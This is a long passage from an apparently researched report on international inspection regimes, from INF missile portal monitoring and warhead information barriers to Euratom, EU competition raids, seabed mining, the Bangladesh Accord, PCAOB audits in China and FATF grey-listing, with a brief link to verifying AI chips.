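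Each side paid for its own inspectors' housing, which the host country built. The Soviet inspectors' apartments near Magna cost $1.6 million and had a swimming pool and a tennis court, the Federation of American Scientists reports. The American inspectors at Votkinsk were mostly employees of another private company, Hughes Technical Services, which supplied up to 23 of the 30 under a contract worth $1.8 million. The INF Treaty's inspection rights at both gates expired on 31 May 2001, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a March 2007 fact sheet from DTRA, the US defence agency that by then ran the American inspections. Russian monitoring at Magna ended, but the Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, a later treaty limiting long-range missiles, and were still there in March 2007.

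### Twenty centimetres at Votkinsk

Missiles left the Votkinsk factory in sealed canisters, so inspectors could not distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 with a tape measure alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the second stage of the SS-20 was 2.87 metres long, and that of the SS-25 was 3.07 metres. The inspectors therefore had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres through the wall of a railway car and a missile canister.

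The treaty gave inspectors two ways to check missiles leaving the factory. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile and have its canister opened, so the factory never knew which shipment they would check. They could also pass every missile car through CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of the second stage. Lajoie acknowledged that anyone was unlikely to smuggle a banned missile disguised as a legal one out of a factory with 30 Americans outside, but the machine would rule that out.

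CargoScan caused the worst dispute of the arrangement. Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in the memoir *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that Soviet officials worried that its X-rays might affect solid rocket fuel and reveal design details. They also asked how the Americans would store the tapes. On 1 March 1990 the Americans asked to scan a missile leaving the plant, and the Soviet side refused because it had not yet agreed that the machine was ready.

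The missile sat in a heated building for eight days, guarded by both countries. On 9 March the Soviet side opened the canister, and the inspectors shone torches along the missile and counted three stages, which suggested an SS-25, since an SS-20 had two. The missile then left without a scan, as did two more that day, and the American Secretary of State protested. A joint team of experts spent five days at Votkinsk changing the operating procedures to meet the Soviet concerns. By the end of the month the machine was scanning missiles, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the changes had not reduced its ability to do what the agreement required.

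The experts could settle the dispute because the Americans needed to know a length, and the Soviet Union's secrets were in other details of the missile. American monitoring at Votkinsk under START began in January 1995, and that treaty did not allow X-rays at all. Inspectors measured the canisters, looked inside them, and recorded each missile's unique number.

### When the secret is the evidence

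The inspectors at Almelo and Magna used much the same method. Negotiators turned a broad promise into a question that inspectors could answer with a physical check, such as whether a pipe was in the wrong place or a rocket stage was too long, and then bargained over the access needed for that check. It helped that a factory needs a gate for large missiles and an enrichment plant needs pipes for its gas, because inspectors could watch these without studying the work inside.

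Gate inspections covered only the plant being watched, so the thirty Americans at Votkinsk could not check missiles made at another factory. The INF Treaty eventually collapsed over the 9M729, a cruise missile from a different Russian manufacturer, which the United States accused Russia of testing beyond the permitted range. By then the gate inspections had been over for years, and the evidence came from American intelligence.

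The 9M729 dispute also lacked an agreed physical test. An article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia show the missile to American experts, who could use the size of its fuel tanks to help judge its range, while covers protected unrelated secrets. The United States had similarly shown Russia its B-1 bombers to demonstrate that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister and gave a range just inside the treaty's limit. The United States stayed away, arguing that a static display could not prove how far the missile could fly, and the treaty ended that August.

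Nuclear warheads are even harder to inspect without revealing secrets. The best proof that a container holds a real warhead is the radiation coming out of it, but a detailed measurement of that radiation could reveal how the warhead is built. Covering part of the object doesn't help if the inspector needs the same measurement that the owner has to hide.

From 2007, Britain and Norway tried to protect secrets during inspections with an information barrier. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute, describes a device that processes a detector's data and shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green light if the object meets the agreed criteria. In June 2009, the two governments also staged a practice visit in Norway to test managed access around a mock dismantlement (UK and Norwegian governments, 2010).

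The barrier protects the measurement, but the owner has to be sure that the box doesn't store or transmit the secret, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged it to report a pass. Whichever side builds the box, the other will worry, and an inspector who wants to take it away to examine it may be asking for a device that has just measured a warhead. No arms control treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is real. Baker argues that similar privacy-preserving checks could answer much of the secrecy objection to inspecting AI chips, but both sides would have to trust the device that performed them.

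## Can an international body inspect and punish a company directly?

A few international bodies can inspect a company and penalise it without going through its government. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, has had this power over nuclear companies since the late 1950s and later gained it over almost every kind of business. The International Seabed Authority can inspect mining companies that sign contracts with it. In Bangladesh, clothing brands and trade unions set up an inspection system by contract, without a treaty.

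### Nuclear companies under Euratom

The six countries that founded Euratom in 1957 accepted outside inspectors partly because they wanted American uranium, which the United States would export only if somebody could trace it and check that it stayed in civilian use. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that some people also saw the system as a way to keep West Germany from building a bomb.

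The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) allows the Commission, under Chapter VII, to penalise "persons or undertakings". An undertaking can be a private firm, a state company or a laboratory. Anyone who runs a plant that makes or uses nuclear material must describe the plant's basic technical features to the Commission and keep records that let the Commission account for the material. The company reports directly to the Commission and then tells its own government what it has sent, whereas under the chemical treaty reports go to the government first.

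The Commission recruits the inspectors and has to consult a country about each one only before that inspector's first assignment there. After that, inspectors who show their credentials must have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. The government can send escorts, but they may not delay the inspectors. If a company refuses entry, the Commission asks the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President has three days to decide. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and get the President's approval afterwards. Because the Commission has no police, national authorities then have to get the inspectors in.

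The Commission can impose four sanctions for breaking these rules:

- a warning;
- the loss of benefits such as financial or technical help;
- up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the company's government choose together;
- the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The treaty does not provide for fines in these cases. Removing nuclear material from a company is less drastic than it sounds, because Euratom formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use in its territory, and companies have only the right to possess and use them. Material that a government is processing for military purposes is exempt, so French warheads are outside the system.

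### A pallet in Lingen

The European Commission has put a company under administration once. The company was Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), a fuel maker in the German town of Lingen. According to the *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), ANF workers left a pallet holding about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium outside near empty containers on 8 May 1990 and forgot about it. Three days later another employee assumed the uranium containers were empty too, replaced their radiation labels and loaded them on to a lorry. The uranium flew from Luxembourg to Seattle as ordinary cargo. The American company that received the shipment found the uranium during a routine radiation check on 15 May, and ANF told the Commission the next day.

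The Commission accepted that this was an accident. ANF's annual stocktake had matched its books to within about 0.1%, and nobody had opened the boxes on the way. But the Commission thought a warning would be too mild and ordered four months of administration, limited to safeguards. The administrator could see every document, enter every office and give orders to managers and staff.

ANF went to court, which automatically suspended the sanction. The European Court of Justice's *Case C-308/90* (1990) records that the Commission then asked for permission to enforce it immediately. Without that permission, a company can delay a four-month sanction for years by suing, which is an important weakness in the system. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993) rejected ANF's arguments that the Commission could punish only ongoing infringements and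 that the sanction was disproportionate. The Commission can therefore punish past breaches, including careless ones.

The European Commission has imposed lighter sanctions since then. In 1997 the Spanish fuel maker Enusa also shipped containers that were supposed to be empty. *Commission Decision of 12 December 1997* (1997) notes that the recipient, General Electric, discovered the mistake, and Enusa received a warning. Mildenstein lists eight sanctions between 1990 and 2006, and all except ANF's were warnings. They went to companies and to public bodies, including Britain's Dounreay nuclear site, where the Commission found serious flaws in the accounts for nuclear material.

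In both shipping cases, the recipient found the uranium and the company that sent it reported the mistake. This suggests that the duty to report did at least as much to expose the mistakes as the inspectors' right of entry. The best-known sanctions also fell on companies that had reported themselves, so we can learn little from them about how Euratom would handle a company trying to deceive it.

The Euratom Supply Agency's *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025) puts the civil nuclear material in the EU at more than 539,000 tonnes, of which 99.94% was subject to both accounting and physical checks on site. The Commission found no evidence of diversion. It carried out 82 inspections with no notice or at most 48 hours' notice in 2020, and 62 in 2021. Most visits are planned in advance, and Mildenstein writes that Euratom does not routinely use methods such as environmental sampling to detect undeclared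 work. Euratom's direct power over companies has therefore made it good at checking whether their declarations are correct, but it relies more on the IAEA to find anything they leave out.

Direct rules are also easier to update than a treaty. The European Commission (2025) replaced the main reporting regulation in July 2025. The new regulation lightens the duties of small users of nuclear material and requires planning for safeguards when some complex plants are designed. It bound companies in every member state on the same day.

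### Dawn raids and turnover fines

The Commission has stronger inspection powers when it investigates price-fixing cartels and other breaches of competition law. Under Regulation 1/2003, it can order a company to submit to an unannounced inspection. Officials may search offices and vehicles, copy files from phones and computers, question staff about the facts and seal a room overnight. The order must state what they are investigating, which stops them from searching for unrelated material. A company can withhold its correspondence with independent European lawyers about its defence, and it does not have to give answers that admit an infringement.

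If the company resists, the national police have to help. Some countries require a judge's permission first, but the judge can check only that the Commission's order is genuine and that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may not decide that the inspection is unnecessary. Searching a director's home always requires a national court's approval.

The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year for obstruction, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it continues to obstruct. A company with an annual turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €1 billion, plus up to about €13.7 million a day.

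In 2006 European Commission officials sealed a room at the German energy company E.ON and found the seal damaged the next morning. E.ON suggested that vibrations or a cleaning product might have caused the damage. The Commission fined the company €38 million without having to prove that anyone had opened the door or taken a document, and the EU courts upheld the fine. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because an employee had deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection.

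Both fines were well below the 1% limit. The maximum fine for running a cartel is 10% of turnover, so a company whose files would prove a cartel might prefer to destroy them and pay the smaller fine for obstruction. Daily penalties can press a company to open a locked cupboard, but they don't help once it has deleted messages. The Commission can raise the cartel fine to punish obstruction if it still has enough evidence to prove the cartel.

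### Nuctech's mailboxes in China

Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, tested how far these powers reach beyond Europe. In April 2024 the Commission ordered the company's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries to accept an inspection under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a 2022 law against foreign government funding that distorts the European market. Its inspection powers and penalties for obstruction are much the same as those in Regulation 1/2003, which covers competition cases.

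The officials wanted the contents of staff mailboxes. According to Wolters Kluwer, Nuctech replied that its parent company kept the messages on servers in China and that handing them over would break Chinese law. The two subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it during the case.

In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president of the EU General Court refused the suspension that the two subsidiaries sought. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, storing messages in China did not show that the subsidiaries lacked access to them, because staff might be able to open them on laptops in Europe. The court also rejected the argument that only the Chinese parent could answer the Commission's request. Batchelor, Junck and colleagues (2024), in *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by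 Foreign Companies*, read the order as support for broad powers over conduct abroad that has significant effects in the EU.

Reuters' *Chinese security firm Nuctech loses appeal against EU inspection* (2025) reported that the EU's highest court had also refused to suspend the inspection. Neither ruling settled whether the inspection was lawful, but Nuctech handed over the data. At a hearing in April 2026, it told the General Court that it had done so "under duress", according to *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid* (Crofts, 2026).

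The Commission was able to reach files in China without sending anyone there because Nuctech had offices, staff and customers in Europe. A company could make this harder by preventing its European employees from opening such files, and the judges asked Nuctech whether its IT setup might undermine enforcement. If European staff really had no access, the Commission would have to put pressure on the parent company, which might decide that keeping the files secret mattered more than the European market.

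### A contract for the seabed

Nobody owns the minerals on the deep seabed beyond national waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of them. A company that wants exclusive rights to explore an area has to sign a contract with the Authority and find a member state to sponsor it, normally the state whose nationality it has. If another state or its citizens control the company, that state may have to sponsor it as well. The Authority has about 30 exploration contracts, some with private companies and others with governments or state bodies.

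Nauru Ocean Resources, which belongs to the Canadian firm The Metals Company, signed an exploration contract with the International Seabed Authority in 2011. The contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, where lumps of rock on the seabed contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Nauru sponsored the company, so its government is responsible for supervising the mining operation. The country has about 12,000 inhabitants, and the contract area is more than 3,000 times its size.

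A sponsor must exercise due diligence over the company, which includes passing suitable laws. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court in Hamburg that the Convention created for these cases, advised that poor sponsors generally have the same duties as rich ones. Otherwise companies could choose whichever sponsor would supervise them least.

The contract also requires the company to file annual reports and to let the Authority's inspectors aboard its ships and installations after reasonable notice. The inspectors may examine equipment, logs and other records, and the company must feed and accommodate them. The Convention separately gives the Authority the right to inspect any installation used for mining activities in the international area. These rights do not include a general search of the company's headquarters. In practice, the Authority has relied heavily on the companies' own reports.

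The Authority can suspend or end a company's contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations if the company has ignored warnings. It can also impose fines in proportion to the offence. Before most penalties take effect, the company must have a reasonable chance to challenge them. Unusually for an international court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber hears cases between the Authority and a private company. Member states must enforce its decisions as they would those of their own highest court. Either side can send a dispute over the meaning of the contract to commercial arbitration.

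The penalties work best if a company cannot get the minerals any other way. The United States never joined the Convention and has its own 1980 law for licensing American companies to mine the deep seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under that law, and The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for one within days. Two of the company's other subsidiaries still held contracts with the Authority at the time. The Authority's secretary-general objected, and in July its council asked a commission of experts to examine whether contractors were breaking their obligations.

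Losing a contract is a much smaller threat to a company that expects to mine without one. The company would still face inspection, because the American law provides for federal observers on mining ships. But the observers would answer to a government that has declared seabed mining a national priority, and other countries would have no right to check their work.

The Authority's members still have some leverage over the company's partners. The Convention bars them from recognising rights to seabed minerals that anyone acquires outside the system. The Metals Company has relied on Allseas, a Swiss-based contractor, for its mining ship and on a Japanese company to process a trial batch of rock. If Switzerland and Japan, which are both members, enforced the rule strictly, the company would have to find another ship and smelter, but a member that wanted cheap nickel might not enforce it.

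### Brands and factories in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working for Western brands had visited factories in the building without checking whether it was structurally safe. Within weeks, dozens of brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union. More than 200 brands eventually joined, including H&M and Zara's owner, Inditex.

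The brands signed the Accord, but the factories did not. The brands promised to make their suppliers admit independent engineers and carry out repairs, to help make the repairs affordable, and to stop buying from suppliers that refused. The Accord published the engineers' findings for each factory, so workers could look up their own building and brands could not easily claim ignorance.

The engineers inspected about 1,600 factories employing roughly two million people and found more than 100,000 hazards, such as locked exits, bad wiring and overloaded columns. By 2020 the factories had completed over 90% of the repairs that the first inspections required. More than 100 factories lost the right to supply the brands. Repairs were often late, but this is the best record of any of these systems for fixing what inspectors found. It helped that a missing fire door is easy to see, and that the factory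 owner gains nothing by keeping it secret once the buyers know.

If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award. In 2016 they brought two cases, administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, accusing two brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time or to help pay for them. Both brands settled after the arbitrators allowed the cases to proceed. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. That was about $13,000 per factory, too little for a major structural repair, but the case showed other brands that the unions were prepared to take them to arbitration. The settlements kept the brands' names secret, although anyone could look up the factories.

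Companies could also stay out of the Accord. Walmart and Gap declined to sign and helped set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, that did not give unions an equal share of control. The Accord also needed the host country's permission to operate. After a factory owner sued, a Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office in 2018. The office stayed open during the appeal, and in 2019 the Accord agreed to hand its work to a new local body.

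That body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over in June 2020, and factory owners sit on its board with brands and unions. Including the owners made the system easier for Bangladesh to accept, but it gave them a say in how inspectors examine their factories. The brands' duties continue under the International Accord, which brands and unions agreed in 2021 and renewed in 2023. The International Accord also led to a programme in Pakistan.

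### Which systems need a shared court?

| System | Why the company has to comply | Strongest penalty | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | Member states gave the Commission authority over civil nuclear companies | Removal of nuclear material | The EU's Court of Justice |
| EU competition law | The company does business in the EU | Fines based on turnover | EU courts |
| Seabed mining | The company signed a contract to get exclusive rights | Loss of the contract | The Seabed Disputes Chamber or arbitrators |
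| Bangladesh Accord | The brand signed a contract, and the factory wants its orders | An arbitration award against the brand; lost orders for the factory | Arbitrators, with national courts to enforce awards |

Euratom and EU competition law could hardly work without a shared court. The Commission investigates a company, decides whether it broke the rules and chooses the penalty, so an outside body has to be able to overrule it. If each country's judges reviewed its decisions separately, a cartel member in one country might escape a fine that its partner across the border had to pay. The court also makes it easier for governments to give up power, because they can challenge the Commission there too. The IAEA has no equivalent court. According to Mildenstein, disputes over its safeguards agreements go to arbitration between the agency and the state, and nobody has ever brought a case.

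A licensing body has less need for a court because it can punish a company by withdrawing its license. The Seabed Authority's members created a court anyway, partly because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars exploring an area that officials could take away without a hearing. Arbitrators could conduct much of the hearing work instead. Neither a court nor an arbitrator helps much if a powerful country outside the system offers the same minerals on easier terms.

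The Accord did not need a shared court, because more than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. The unions could in principle enforce an award against a Swedish brand in Sweden and a German one in Germany. Brands and unions could also set up the system quickly, without waiting for governments to negotiate and ratify a treaty. But an arbitration award binds only the parties, and the factory owners were not parties. If an owner refused entry, the engineers could ask the brands to cancel their orders, but they could not call the police to let them in.

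## What does financial regulation show about inspecting firms across borders?

Financial regulators, like the engineers in Bangladesh, usually cannot force a foreign firm to let them in. But they can cut it off from investors, dollars or other banks, and they have used that power to read files that no treaty entitled them to see. Their hardest case was a dispute between the United States and China over the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York.

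### Audit files and state secrets

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish accounts, and an outside accounting firm has to audit them. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed and investors lost faith in auditors. The Board's inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the work papers, in which the auditors recorded what they tested and found, to check whether the evidence supported the firm's conclusion. They do not audit the company again. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States has to register with the Board and accept inspection, wherever the firm's offices are.

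For more than a decade, China refused to let the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspect audit work papers. The Chinese authorities treated the papers as possible state secrets, because those for an oil company might contain data on its reserves and those for an internet company might describe millions of customers. They also objected to a foreign regulator exercising power on Chinese soil. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the Board's account of the talks, in which China insisted on reviewing the papers before the Board saw them and on having a cooperation agreement first. Such agreements were normal, and the Board had signed them with more than 20 other authorities, but it could not get one with China that worked.

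An auditor in Shanghai therefore could not obey both countries' laws. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets and the Board, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting networks for withholding papers from its fraud investigations. A judge ruled in 2014 that the four largest should lose the right to audit American-listed companies for six months. They settled the next year for $500,000 each. The Chinese regulator began to pass papers for particular investigations to the SEC, but the Board's routine inspections remained blocked.

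In April 2020, the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, which had listed on Nasdaq a year earlier, admitted that employees had invented about $310 million of sales. The Senate passed a bill on foreign auditors the following month. The scandal was an odd argument for the bill, because Luckin's Chinese auditor had helped uncover the fraud, but it made the risk to American investors easy to understand.

### A ban that hits the client

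Under the U.S. *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2020), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board decides whether a foreign government's position prevents it from fully inspecting auditors in that country. If so, the SEC identifies every listed company that uses an auditor there. After the SEC identifies a company for three consecutive years, its shares can no longer trade on an American exchange or over the counter. The company can end a first ban by hiring an auditor that the Board has inspected. If the SEC identifies it again, the new ban lasts at least five years.

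The government in Beijing was refusing access to the auditor's files, but the penalty fell on the auditor's client and its shareholders. This looks unfair, since the client could not order its government to grant access. But Chinese companies had a great deal to lose and could lobby their own officials, as American diplomats had done for years without success. Congress also left the SEC no discretion, because the Act says that it "shall prohibit" trading. Officials might otherwise have hesitated to impose a ban that would also hurt American shareholders.

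In December 2021 the Board formally decided that it could not completely inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Fifteen of these firms had signed audit reports for 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion, according to PCAOB (2021). The first companies could have lost their listings in 2024.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The Board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022. The two sides never published it, as the law firm Davis Polk notes in *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*, but each described the main terms. The Board would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, see complete work papers and keep what it needed, and question anyone involved in an audit. Documents would pass through Chinese officials, who would also help arrange interviews and take part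 in them. Inspectors could read a few items, such as personal data, but not take them away, which is a financial version of managed access.

The Board treated its first visit as a test of the agreement. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes how more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Hong Kong. They deliberately chose kinds of audits that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They began with five audits, later added two in which the firms had done part of the work for another auditor, and added an eighth because of something one firm disclosed on the first day. Asking for a new file after arriving is a good way to find out whether the host has prepared only the files it expected to show. The inspectors also had documents sent to them halfway through the visit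 and again at the end, to check that they could keep copies.

Chinese officials met every request, and on 15 December the Board withdrew its finding against China. Outsiders must take much of this on trust, because the agreement is secret and the Board had an interest in announcing a success. The Board's inspection reports offer some independent reassurance, because they are so unflattering that the firms seem not to have shown inspectors only their best work.

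PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits they examined and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. The combined rate was 88%, compared with about 40% for all the audits PCAOB inspected worldwide that year. However, the sample was tiny, and inspectors had chosen the audits partly for their risk. PCAOB described the results as similar to those of other first inspections around the world. Such a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion, so the accounts may still have been accurate.

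In November 2023, the PCAOB imposed fines totaling $7.9 million, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2023). The previous record for any firm based in China was $50,000. PwC's Hong Kong and mainland firms paid $7 million between them for failing to stop employees from sharing answers to internal training tests. The PCAOB learned about the sharing through its inspections. Shandong Haoxin, a small firm, and four of its auditors paid $940,000 after the firm falsified an audit report. The firm also had to hire and pay for an independent monitor.

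China could punish the same firms far more severely. In September 2024 its regulators fined PwC's mainland firm 441 million yuan, about $62 million, and suspended it for six months over its audits of the property developer Evergrande. The United States had fined that firm $3 million. Even when a foreign inspector exposes a problem, the home state can often impose the heaviest penalty.

### Did the threat of delisting work?

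Deloitte's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Firms* (2022) quotes Erica Williams, then the Board's chair, as saying that the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had a reason to flatter Congress, so the timing of the access is better evidence that the leverage mattered.

The SEC began naming companies at risk of a ban in March 2022, and Chinese shares in New York fell sharply. In April the Chinese securities regulator began handing over documents the Board had requested in March. It also proposed dropping a rule requiring Chinese officials to lead any on-site inspection by a foreign regulator. The agreement came four months later. The 2012 case fits this pattern, because a smaller threat, aimed only at the auditors, had produced a smaller concession.

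Another possible explanation is that China wanted to calm investors after its crackdown on its own technology companies had wiped out much of their market value. Vice-Premier Liu He promised in March 2022 to support overseas listings for this reason. But this concern probably made the American threat more effective, since a government trying to steady its companies' share prices has the most reason to avoid a wave of delistings.

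Beijing also reduced what it stood to lose by allowing inspections. The ride-hailing company Didi, which held detailed data on maps and journeys, left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022. On 12 August, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave too. Inspectors still had access to some sensitive files, because the Board inspected audits of state-owned companies that autumn, but the five companies' departure limited how much inspectors would see in later years.

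The threat of delisting was therefore probably necessary, but it may have worked only because China could withdraw some of its most sensitive companies from American exchanges. Such withdrawals are tolerable in finance, since American investors don't need protection from a company whose shares they can no longer buy. They would ruin an arms control agreement, because a government could withdraw its most suspicious factory from inspection and keep using it.

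### A board under pressure at home

By September 2025 the PCAOB was in its fourth year of inspections in China and Hong Kong and had reported critical findings at every firm it had inspected there. In *Financial Statement Auditors*, George Botic, then its acting chair, raised a new concern about mainland Chinese companies that use auditors outside China. About 70 mainland companies had gone public in the United States so far that year, and most of them used such auditors. The PCAOB can reach an auditor in New York or Singapore more easily than one in Shanghai, but the companies' warehouses, customers and bank records are in China, and a small foreign firm may know little about them.

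The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to abolish the Board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal. Williams left that July at the SEC's request. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, then appointed new leaders and told senators they would look into whether China was gaming the audit agreement (Roland 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

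Under its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, the Board has relaxed some rules and tightened its approach elsewhere. It proposed to drop a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. It also planned to close the office that represented investors, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). In November it created five specialist enforcement units. *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) describes this as an effort to strengthen the Board's investigations.

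Inspections in China have continued through all this. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Logothetis became the first head of the Board to visit mainland China. He watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the officials responsible for the agreement. The Board has no finding in force that any country is blocking access, but it must reconsider this at least once a year. If China blocked access, it would risk a new countdown, which was shortened to two years in December 2022.

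### Grading the state instead of the firm

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board examines auditors itself, so its inspectors had to travel to Hong Kong. Most international financial bodies leave inspections to each country and examine the country instead.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. It began in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left its foreign partners with heavy losses. The committee sets standards for matters such as capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The standards have no legal force. Each member writes them into its own rules and sends its own supervisors to inspect its banks. Since 2012, teams from other members have compared each member's rules with the standards and published one of four grades.

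The Basel Committee gave the European Union the second-worst grade, "materially non-compliant", in December 2014, partly because the EU exempted banks from holding extra capital against certain losses on derivatives contracts with industrial companies, pension funds and governments. European lawmakers largely kept the exemption. A poor grade embarrasses a government and gives its critics an argument, but it carries no automatic penalty.

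Banks can also apply matching rules differently, which a reviewer who reads only the rulebooks would miss. In 2013 the Committee published an exercise in which 32 large banks had assessed the risk of the same borrowers. Their judgements differed so much that a bank with a typical capital ratio of 10% might have reported anything from 8% to 12%.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, grades countries and has found a way to make poor grades financially damaging. It and its regional partners cover more than 200 jurisdictions. A team of officials from other countries reads a country's laws, visits for two or three weeks and interviews regulators, police and banks. It then grades the country against 40 recommendations, which mostly concern laws and institutions, and separately on 11 measures of how well the system works. The team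 does not inspect individual banks for violations.

The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" of states under increased monitoring. Many foreign banks then demand more paperwork from clients in those countries or stop dealing with them, although the FATF does not ask anyone to punish listed countries. The European Union normally adds grey-listed countries to its own list of high-risk states, which obliges European banks to make extra checks. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in a 2021 study that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a listing.

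South Africa's case shows how the FATF increases pressure on a country. An assessment published in October 2021 found the country weak on 20 of the 40 recommendations and on all 11 measures of effectiveness. The government had about a year to improve before the FATF decided whether to list it. Parliament hurried through two laws in December 2022, one of which amended five existing acts, but the FATF still listed the country in February 2023. It gave South Africa 22 tasks, including more investigations of complex money laundering and better information about who really owns companies. South Africa left the list in October 2025.

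Its parliament passed the laws within weeks, but police and prosecutors took years to show results. The FATF began to grade effectiveness in 2013 because countries had learned to pass model laws and then do little to apply them. The FATF's 2022 review found that countries had adequate laws and institutions for 76% of the recommendations, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that their results in practice were much weaker.

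For their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed about 3,700 firms that set up companies, sending more than 7,400 emails to over 180 countries. FATF rules say that someone should find out who is behind a new company. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States, even though tax havens have a worse reputation. The results suggest that a country's laws and reputation are a poor guide to what its firms do, and that an undercover test can reveal more than an interview with the regulator.

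### Searching Swiss banks for wartime accounts

In the 1990s Swiss banks let outsiders examine records that they had protected for half a century. Many Jews had put money in Switzerland before and during the Second World War. Their heirs complained that the banks denied that accounts existed or demanded death certificates, which the Nazi camps had not issued. In February 1996 the Swiss Bankers Association announced that its own search had found 775 dormant accounts from that period, worth 38.7 million Swiss francs, but few of its critics believed that it had found them all.

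That May the association signed an agreement with the World Jewish Congress and the World Jewish Restitution Organization. It was a contract between private bodies and did not rest on a treaty. Each side chose three members of a committee led by Paul Volcker, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The agreement promised the committee's auditors unrestricted access to the banks' relevant files.

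Swiss law made it a crime for a banker to reveal a customer's affairs, so the committee hired large international accounting firms with Swiss licences to search the files for it. Their staff could read customers' names because bank secrecy bound them too, and they reported their findings to the committee without breaching it. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which supervised the banks, backed the search with its authority, so a bank that resisted would have had to answer to its regulator.

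The auditors looked for the records of 254 banks that existed in 1945. Those banks had opened about 6.8 million accounts between 1933 and 1945, and records survived for about 4.1 million of them. Swiss law had required banks to keep records for only ten years, so most of the destruction was legal. Hundreds of accountants worked on the search at its peak, and computers compared account holders' names with lists of Holocaust victims. In December 1999 the committee reported 53,886 accounts with a probable or possible link to a victim, or about 1.3% of those with surviving records. This figure includes closed accounts, so it is not directly comparable with the banks' 775, but it shows that the banks' own search had told the public little.

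The committee found no evidence of an organised effort to steal from victims or destroy their records, but it found that some banks had deceived heirs who asked about accounts and that others had let fees use up the balances. The banks paid for the whole search, which cost several hundred million francs.

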